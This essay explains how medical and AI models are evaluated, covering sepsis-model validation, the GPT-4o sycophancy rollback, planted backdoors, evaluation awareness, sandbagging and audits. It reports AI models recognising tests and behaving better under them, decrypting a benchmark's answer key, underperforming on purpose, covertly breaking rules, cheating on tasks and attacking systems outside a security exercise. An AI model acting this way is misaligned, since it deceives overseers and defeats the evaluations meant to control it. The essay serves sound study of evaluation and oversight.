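Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, not deep learning, but it was proprietary, so hospitals had to rely largely on the company's figures or on their own tests of its output.

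Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), University of Michigan researchers measured an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays. According to a summary by the NHLBI, a US government health institute, the model missed sepsis in 1,709 of the 2,552 stays where it occurred (67%), while sending alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

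The results seem to have differed mostly because the two tests measured different things. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted, since an alert is of little use by then. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from IHPI, a University of Michigan research institute, that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The model also took antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from doctors who already suspected it.

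Tests at ten more hospitals could have produced similarly reassuring figures if they had used Epic's definition. The useful measurement was the time between each alert and the first treatment, which hospitals already record. Black-box testing was therefore sufficient if the assessor defined a failure as an alert that came too late to help.

Later studies found that the Epic sepsis model's performance varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from external validations that range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A follow-up study described in IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* found that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

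Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own data. The company reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time an outside test gave broadly similar results. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the second did better at each. The table gives the second version's results at the score cutoff that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

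| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged visits that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The required cut-off score varied so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. The AUC would not show this, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients.

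The last column shows the patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out because Epic advises against using the model's scores at that stage. Counting them as misses, as Kläs and colleagues do with inputs outside a model's range, would lower the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model caught from 60% to about 42%.

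All four health systems in the study had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results do not show how it would perform at a hospital that skipped this step. The alerts were also live, and may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. The researchers found no change in the overall sepsis rate, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first.

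### What outside tests find now

External validation tests a model on data from somewhere that played no part in its development. Results are mixed. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed six imaging models, and all did at least slightly worse on outside data. A table in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) includes one brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a hospital in India, and a model of speech or movement whose accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on unfamiliar languages. These figures probably overstate how well models in the field work on outside data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered did any external validation, and teams with stronger models may be more inclined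 to try it.

An external test also needs results for subgroups. In *External validation of a top-ranked model*, Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026) tested a network that had come second in a 2020 competition to find blood clots in the lungs. Its AUC was 0.94 on scans of 1,038 patients in Dresden.

| Largest clot found | Patients | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| In a main artery | 136 | 0 |
| In a medium-sized branch | 303 | 55 (18%) |
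| Only in the smallest branches | 72 | 45 (63%) |

The competition had not focused on clots confined to the smallest branches, so a good result in it was no evidence of how well the network detected them. The researchers found the weakness by having radiologists label these cases separately. They also rechecked the 17 scans on which the network had apparently raised a false alarm. Five showed a clot that the original labels had missed. On another scan, the network had mistaken a chest drain for a clot.

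The kind of error can also change from one site to another. *NeuroPlast* (2026) describes a pneumonia model trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou. On images from Qatar and Bangladesh, its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. It still caught 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but raised false alarms for about 41% of the healthy patients. A skin-cancer model in the same study made the more dangerous error of missing cancers. It caught 45.2% of melanomas in its original data from Vienna, which was already poor, and only 18.6% in Barcelona.

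"Another site" can mean several things. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* (2026) distinguishes tests on a later period, another place, another device and another population, and warns that passing one of these tests is no evidence of passing the others. For the scan model, testing at a second hospital with the same make of scanner would cover different patients but not a different make of scanner.

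An outside test also has to be large enough. Zech and colleagues' Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases. If a new hospital supplied that many urgent scans and the model flagged them all, the upper limit on its miss rate would still be 7.4% at 95% confidence. That result would rule out a collapse like the one in Barcelona, but it would not show that the model meets a 1% limit.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

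In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's checks before it released a new model. The company ran automated tests of abilities and behaviour, safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users, and an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the model. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

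The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. A model that has learned to please people will tend to score well on measures of user approval. Running the test on a hundred times as many users would have measured that approval more precisely, but it still wouldn't have measured the harm.

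OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have caused the problem together, although each had looked beneficial on its own. Good results for individual changes are therefore weak evidence about the complete update.

A different black-box test would probably have detected the fault. A tester could ask the model to judge the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. Like the test with swapped X-ray markers, this is a perturbation test, since it changes a detail that should not affect the verdict. The tester could then set a limit on how often the verdict improves when the plan is presented as the user's own.

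OpenAI also had reason to run such a test. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. An assessor can check such a document line by line to see which test measures each requirement. Any requirement without a test is a gap, however good the other scores are. The testers' unease was another signal, too vague to serve as a failure rate, but it could have prompted OpenAI to spend a few days working out how to measure what bothered them.

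OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it had concluded from early use that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. It has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over behaviour problems, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good.

No list of requirements will cover every fault. An automated audit of replayed conversations, like the one that found calculator hacking, is one way to search more widely. Flattery might be harder to detect this way, because a single flattering reply can look like ordinary encouragement, while using a browser as a calculator leaves a clear record.

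## Hidden triggers and models that recognise tests

A trigger is an input feature that causes behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show. Suppose the scan model flags every urgent scan except those with one manufacturer's date stamp. When the hospital network tested the model, one urgent scan in 1,000 had the stamp. A test of 299 urgent scans had a 74% chance of including none with the stamp, in which case the model passed with a perfect score. The network has since bought more of that manufacturer's scanners, and the model now misses half of all urgent scans because they have the stamp.

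This trigger arose by accident, but someone who trains a model can also plant one on purpose. In language models, the signs that distinguish a test from real use can act as a trigger.

### Rare in tests, common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) describes such a fault as having a trigger that appears in a share e of test inputs and a share d of inputs in use. If the tests are a random sample, the chance that none of m tests contains the trigger is (1 − e)ᵐ. As in the zero-failure rule, a tester therefore needs about 3/e tests for a 95% chance that at least one contains it. If e is one in a million, that is about 3 million tests.

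A failure that is rare in tests and equally rare in use does limited harm, and the usual confidence bound covers it. A hidden trigger is worse because a low failure rate in tests puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

To see how far off an estimate can be, suppose e is one in a million and d is one half. One model fails whenever the trigger is present and never otherwise, so its failure rate in use is 50%. A second model is identical except that the trigger has no effect on it, so it never fails. An evaluator runs 100,000 random tests on one of the two, without knowing which, and estimates its failure rate in use.

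1. The chance that no test contains the trigger is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or 90.5%.
2. In that case both models give the same results, so the evaluator reports the same estimate, r, for either.
3. The error is r if the model is the safe one and 0.5 − r if it is the other. These add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more, whatever r the evaluator chooses.
4. For at least one of the models, the expected error is therefore no less than 0.905 × 0.25, or about 0.23.

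Srivastava's theorem gives a general lower bound of

(d × L / 4) × (1 − e)ᵐ,

where L is the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger, at most 1. Here it comes to 0.125 × 0.905, or 0.113. The theorem's figure is half the one above because its proof reduces the estimate to a yes-or-no decision about which model the evaluator has, which gives away a factor of two. Even the weaker bound means an expected error of at least 11 percentage points. The zero-failure rule, applied to the same 100,000 clean tests, would put the failure rate below 0.003%. That limit is correct for inputs like those in the test, but half the inputs in use are different.

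The bound shrinks once the evaluator can run enough tests to encounter the trigger. It is 0.046 at a million tests and 0.006 at 3 million.

### What an evaluator who knows the conditions of use can do

The theorem assumes that the two models behave identically on every input without the trigger and unmistakably differently on every input with it, and that the evaluator has no inputs from real use. Srivastava states that this is a worst case and that the result does not imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. A real fault may be easier to find because it can also affect inputs similar to the trigger. For example, a model that ignores scans with one date stamp might also do slightly worse on scans with similar stamps.

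The assumption about real use matters most in practice. If half of the inputs in use contain the trigger, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five drawn at random will contain it, so five relevant inputs make a better test than 100,000 irrelevant ones. Srivastava's examples are a car tested on few snowy roads and sold to someone in a snowy region, and a chatbot tested on few abusive messages and released to people who mostly write such messages. Developers would not need much foresight to test for either case.

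Choosing test inputs cleverly helps less if the evaluator has no idea what the trigger is. Srivastava considers a trigger that covers a randomly scattered one-millionth of all possible inputs. An evaluator who makes 100,000 queries has at most a 10% chance of hitting it, no matter how they choose the queries or what they learn from earlier answers. But a trigger scattered like this is, on average, just as rare in use, so the guaranteed error is only about two in 10 million. A trigger can be both practically impossible to find and common in use only if somebody knows where it is and supplies it.

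### Triggers that no feasible querying can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting undetectable backdoors in machine learning models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can use cryptography to plant a trigger that an evaluator cannot find with any feasible number of queries. Whoever holds a secret key can alter almost any input so that it sets off the hidden behaviour, while anyone without the key can only guess which inputs would do so.

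Srivastava proves a related result in which whoever supplies the deployed model's inputs holds the key. They can put the trigger in every input, while each guess by an evaluator succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of the code in bits. With a 128-bit code, a trillion guesses would have about one chance in 3 × 10²⁶ of success.

These results concern triggers that someone builds deliberately, and are not evidence that normal training produces them. They also rest on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and Srivastava's version assumes that the evaluator cannot run the lock's check separately. Cruder triggers, such as a fixed keyword, may be much easier to find.

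A locked trigger also has practically no effect on people who lack the key, because they will not set it off by chance. An acceptance test can therefore still support a claim about accidental failures among ordinary users, but not a claim that the supplier is honest. A buyer with reason to doubt the supplier needs evidence about how the supplier built the model.

### When the test itself is the signal

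Evaluation awareness can have the same effect without a planted trigger. If a model behaves differently when an input looks like a test, the trigger is whatever makes an input look real. Nearly every input in actual use has that trigger, but almost none of the inputs in conventional tests may have it. For instance, when OpenAI asked copies of GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, the copies labelled almost all those from conventional tests as evaluations. Running more tests of the same kind would leave e close to zero.

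Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Evaluation Differential* that a model's behaviour now depends partly on signs that it is being tested. They make no claim about awareness in a philosophical sense. They define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in realistic ones. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, which meets a 10% limit. If testing suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%.

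An assessor needs separate misbehaviour rates for test-like and realistic conversations, because an average over both cannot reveal a difference between them. Over an equal mixture, a model that misbehaves in every test-like conversation and in no realistic one averages 50%, and so does a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

If a model does something dangerous in a test, it can do it, at least under those conditions. The test is weaker evidence of how often the model does it, and a claim that the rate stays below a limit may be wrong if the model suppresses the behaviour in tests.

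Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) discusses BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure facts on the web. In some cases, Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the questions were recognisable because they were extremely specific and combined many conditions, unlike most questions from ordinary users. The score therefore partly measured the model's ability to find an answer key.

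### How often models recognise tests

Researchers check a model's written reasoning or its activations for signs that it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such signs in the model's written reasoning in two settings. The first was a set of six scenarios, run by the outside testing group Apollo Research, designed to bring out deception and sabotage. The second was OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks.

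*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The figures are the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, meaning that the readings connected the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made.

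| Setting | Model | Share showing recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's scenarios, written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding tasks, written reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Anthropic's audits, internal readings | Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
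| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Within each setting the newest model has the highest rate, but rates from different settings are not comparable. The figures are unstable even within Apollo's work. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found stated recognition of a test in 16% of its samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The 43% is well above the 27.7% in the table, and the 16% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

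In the simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also had a higher rate of test recognition. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model wrote anything that suggested recognition, the reduction was about 57%. Written recognition therefore does not account for Astra's better result, although unwritten recognition still could.

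### Recognition that stays out of the written reasoning

Models seem to commonly recognise tests without writing that they have done so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives a breakdown by turn (one step of a conversation). Internal readings suggested recognition in about 29% of whole transcripts, which contain many turns.

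| What the investigators found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No sign of recognition | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written recognition only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Clear internal signs that the model recognised the test appeared in 6.8% of turns, but the model wrote about the test in fewer than one in 20 of those. An assessor who reads only the written reasoning would miss the rest. One who uses only the internal readings would also miss many cases, since nearly three quarters of the 1.1% of turns with written recognition showed no clear internal sign. A low count from either method is therefore poor evidence that a model has not recognised the test.

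Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's results from another tool, which translates a model's activations into text. It found signs that the model recognised a test on about 26% of the problems in a coding test and 16% of the cases in a test of destructive behaviour, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The low rate in real conversations suggests that the tool was not finding recognition everywhere.

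Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six openly released models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts to find a direction in each model's activations that separated prompts mentioning a real user from prompts mentioning an AI evaluator. This direction also separated real chat messages from test questions, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Real messages and test questions differ in many other ways, including style and subject, which may explain some of that separation.

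The models rarely wrote about being in a test, and a judge found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal signal did not reliably predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, as the correlation never exceeded 0.19. But when the researchers pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side, the models they tried wrote about tests more, so the signal can influence what a model writes.

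Written reasoning can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI uses the term metagaming for reasoning about how a grader, reward or monitor will treat an answer. In one experimental training run, this reasoning became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

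### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Test recognition is a problem for an assessor only if it changes the model's behaviour, so its effect on behaviour matters more than its rate. Developers report much less about the effect. Cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives neither its direction nor its size. In an earlier card, for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said that written recognition of tests was significantly higher than in previous models but had so far shown only modest effects on behaviour.

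The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change whether a model recognises a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo on covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule. Covert behaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, and less common when they introduced such reasoning. Training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more likely to recognise tests, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from recognition.

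An outsider can run a simpler version with black-box access. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task in which models often cheat and added one line telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

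An assessor who used only the labelled version would have put the newer model's cheating rate at about a fifth of its rate without the label. The author calls the findings very tentative. They come from a single task, picked because it seemed the most telling, and the task was an obvious trap even without the label. If Fable 5.2 sometimes recognised the unlabelled version as a test too, the comparison understates the effect of recognising a test.

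Paired tests like this need few runs when the misbehaviour is common. About 30 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 34% to 7%. For a fall from 0.5% to 0.1%, the tester would need nearly 3,000 runs of each. The method is therefore least practical for the rare, severe failures that matter most in a decision on release.

### Evaluators who would not give a verdict

Heidari and colleagues cite a case from a 2026 Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The model had so often said it was in a test that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

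Anthropic withheld the full results of one of its own sets of tests from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison (2025) quotes. The set was built on three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, and variations on them. The model had clearly recognised all three scenarios, so Anthropic assumed that it had recognised the variations too, and did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real emergency.

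Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how little a precise failure rate helps when a model recognises tests. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The usual calculation puts Astra's rate in that scenario below about 0.26% at 95% confidence. Apollo nonetheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model recognised so many of the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

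An assessor seems right to decline to give a verdict if the claim is about how often a model deceives people in use. The developer then has to decide on release without that evidence, and readers can easily overlook a refusal in a long document. The assessor can make it more noticeable by stating which claim the tests failed to support.

### Why a failed attempt does not prove inability

Assessors often want to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. Suppose a chatbot fails all of 299 attempts at a harmful task. The zero-failure rule, applied to successes instead of failures, puts its success rate on such attempts below 1% at 95% confidence. This bound describes the model's behaviour, and it limits what the model can do only if the model was trying and the tester had found the best way to ask.

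Tests can also be too easy. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few difficult tasks. It still judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on information from Anthropic and trends across earlier models.

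Deliberate underperformance is a different obstacle that harder tasks do not remove. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* (Apollo Research, 2025) reported that GPT-5 sometimes did worse on tests on purpose to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly affected its deceptive behaviour, so the result does not show how often it would underperform without such a goal.

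*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) explains why tests are so one-sided in these cases. In an eye test, for example, people who cannot tell red from green will eventually fail if the examiner checks enough pairs of colours, because they have to give the same answer to two colours that look alike to them. People with full colour vision can pass, but they can also answer exactly as a colour-blind person would. Passing therefore proves that someone can tell the colours apart, but failing does not prove that they can't.

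Mahran's version applies to any examiner and examinee. Each partitions all possible inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart, so its answer can depend only on which group the input belongs to.

- If the examinee's groups subdivide the examiner's, the examinee can ignore its finer distinctions and answer as the examiner's equal would. Nothing in its answers reveals the extra ability.
- If the examinee puts two inputs in one group and the examiner can tell them apart, the examinee must answer both in the same way. An examiner who tries both will see the mistake, provided that no single answer is acceptable for both.

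The paper also defines an "echo test", in which the examiner sends an input and accepts any reply that it cannot distinguish from that input. Mahran proves that no other test the examiner can grade establishes more about which inputs the examinee can tell apart. But a pass shows only that the examinee can tell apart any inputs that the examiner can. The test is misleading as a detector of concealment because, with exhaustive testing, it flags every honestly weaker model and passes a stronger one that presents itself as the examiner's equal.

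A more discerning examiner increases what such a test can establish, but pressing the model harder does not. Adding a second monitor helps only if it can distinguish inputs that the existing monitors confuse. If a model perfectly imitates a weaker one, no examiner can detect the imitation from behaviour alone. A safety case that infers inability only from behaviour must therefore assume that the model cooperated.

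The theory describes what is possible in principle for an examinee that has no memory between tests and can work out any imitation, however complicated. Real models may imitate weaker ones inconsistently and reveal that they are doing so. Telling inputs apart is also only part of an ability, since a model may distinguish a sound proof from a faulty one without being able to write either.

Mahran discusses two approaches researchers have tried for detecting deliberate underperformance. One adds random noise to a model's weights, which normally worsens performance but can improve it if the model is holding back. The other uses further training or different prompts to bring out abilities the model did not show. Success with either proves that the ability was there, but failure does not rule out that the model is hiding it. Reading the model's reasoning is not a dependable alternative, because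 OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform, could do so undetected by monitors built to catch it.

### Misbehaviour that the test may have produced

Models may also behave worse in tests than in use, not only better. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that some measured misbehaviour may occur because a model that has learned to please people produces the striking behaviour that safety researchers seem to be looking for.

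A scheming model that hides bad behaviour from evaluators should behave well whenever it suspects a test. Baek and colleagues told several models that they were talking to real users, but the models still classified 15% to 55% of the prompts as tests. Prompts in the style of an AI researcher raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. Models can therefore suspect a test even in the "real use" half of an experiment, so misbehaviour there is weaker evidence of scheming than it appears.

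They also examined the activations of one 20-billion-parameter model as it processed responses from an earlier experiment on faking good behaviour. When the prompt said the conversation was monitored, the activity of features associated with ratings rose about three times as much as that of features associated with detection or with protecting the model's goals. Further training that made models more sycophantic also made them more sensitive to signs of testing.

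This is suggestive but does not rule out scheming. The recognition rates and the misbehaviour come from different sets of prompts, so they do not show a model misbehaving in a conversation it took for a test. Asking a model whether it is in a test may also make it more suspicious. Baek and colleagues point out that a sophisticated schemer might misbehave despite suspecting a test, for example because it did not trust the signs. They claim that current methods cannot tell the two explanations apart.

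The UK's AI Security Institute faced a similar ambiguity when testing GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card. In simulated security exercises, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In its reasoning, the model often raised the possibility that its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger in real use. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then acted outside their instructions. A model that makes that mistake could do real damage by behaving as it did in the test.

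Both the direction and the size of the bias are therefore uncertain. An assessor cannot tell whether the misbehaviour rate from a recognisable test is too high or too low without evidence of how the same model behaves when the signs of testing are absent.

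## What access to the model's internals and history adds

Better tests can reduce doubt about whether a model behaves in use as it did under test, but an assessor can also look for evidence in the model's internals or in the records of its development. However, Brundage and colleagues describe black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, and according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition is leading companies to restrict access to their data and designs more tightly. Researchers and professional auditors disagree about how much this limited access matters.

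### The dispute over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes five limits of audits that use only inputs and outputs.

1. Nobody can try every input, so testers pick those that seem relevant. Such tests are unreliable for finding planted triggers and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training.
2. Testers cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot blocks a dangerous request, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter around it stepped in.
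3. Results can mislead. A system may pass simple tests for discrimination although its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those cases alone.
4. Explanations based on outputs are unreliable. The reasons that language models give for their decisions often do not match how they reached them.
5. A list of failures is little help in fixing their cause. Developers can train on the failed examples, but the underlying problem may remain.

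Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms for businesses and regulators, replied to each point in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. She does not have to guess which inputs are relevant, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated actual people. She grants that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot study components, explain decisions or repair faults, but denies that auditors should do these things. In her view, an auditor's job is to decide whether a system is harming people, and an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. She does not care how a system reasons if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

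O'Neil's argument is strong for a system already in use, if somebody has recorded its effects. Hospital records of alerts and treatments, for example, were enough to expose the weakness of Epic's sepsis model. Her method is less useful before release, when there is no history to examine, or when conditions are about to change. The scan model that relied on a trauma centre's label would have passed a check on every scan from the previous year. Monitoring would have caught the problem once the label disappeared, but knowing that the model relied on the label would have made the problem foreseeable.

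Casper and colleagues also describe what testers could do with further access. With gradients, a program can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, instead of searching for them by trial and error. Testers can alter the model's activations, which may reveal failures that are hard to trigger with prompts. They can also train the model on a few harmful examples to see whether an ability that safety training appeared to remove comes back.

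A model's internals might provide evidence that a fault is absent. If nothing in its activations distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, the model could not be tailoring its answers to their politics. But failing to find a difference could also mean that the tool used to look for it was too weak.

Records of how a model was built help an assessor decide what to test, even without access to the model's weights. An assessor who knew that OpenAI had rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings would have had good reason to test for flattery. An assessor who knew where the pneumonia X-rays came from would have had reason to check whether the network might be recognising the hospital.

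Developers worry that such access could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that assessors could work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do, or run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights.

### Language models with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure the value of access by planting a known fault and counting how often auditors find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly released language model. Some, such as flattery, showed up in ordinary answers, while others, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in particular settings. The researchers combined two methods of planting each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to disclose it, which gave four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in all.

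An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. With plain chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The researchers then let the agent write the first words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or give it raw text to continue. None of these tools helped by itself, but the success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0% when another model generated many varied prompts for them. All three tools need only the model's inputs and outputs, although an ordinary chat window does not allow such prompts.

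The five tools that used internals gave mixed results.

| How researchers planted the behaviour | Training against disclosure | Average effect of internal tools, compared with plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | About 7 points better |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point of difference |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

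The best black-box tool found over 80% of the behaviours planted with documents, but on the hardest models (last row), no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

The agent sometimes failed to reach the right answer even when internal tools gave it the right evidence. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, splits a model's activations into many "features" that people can try to label. In a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, it found features for the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool pushed the activations towards "honesty", which made models report faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. A more capable agent might have used the evidence better.

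Some of the apparent benefit of internal tools may only reflect poor questioning. If a model would describe its hidden rule when asked the right way, reading the rule from its activations adds nothing. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small language models. Each made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on up to four of ten listed facts. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and then predicted others. The table shows how often it was right.

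| Model's explanation | Ten decisions only | With the explanation | With the best internal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| None trained | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

The best internal tool uses gradients to estimate how much each fact affected the decision. Other internal tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit. The gradient tool helped most when the model's own explanation was missing or false. For these models, its advantage was about 10 points when the auditor saw only three decisions and shrank as the auditor saw more, so more tests can partly make up for a lack of access.

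In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, four teams of human auditors with different levels of access investigated a language model with a hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found the objective.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained some models to underperform on tests, and another team had to identify them. Black-box methods failed when the first team trained a model to imitate the outputs of a weaker one, as Mahran's theory would predict. Detectors that used activations did better, but harmless quirks, such as a habit of using double negatives, caused false alarms.

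Being able to train the models was more useful. Training a model on a single correct answer from a test consistently restored its hidden performance on that test. But this sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. That ambiguity matters little to an assessor who wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score is the relevant one either way.

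### Clinical models audited by queries alone

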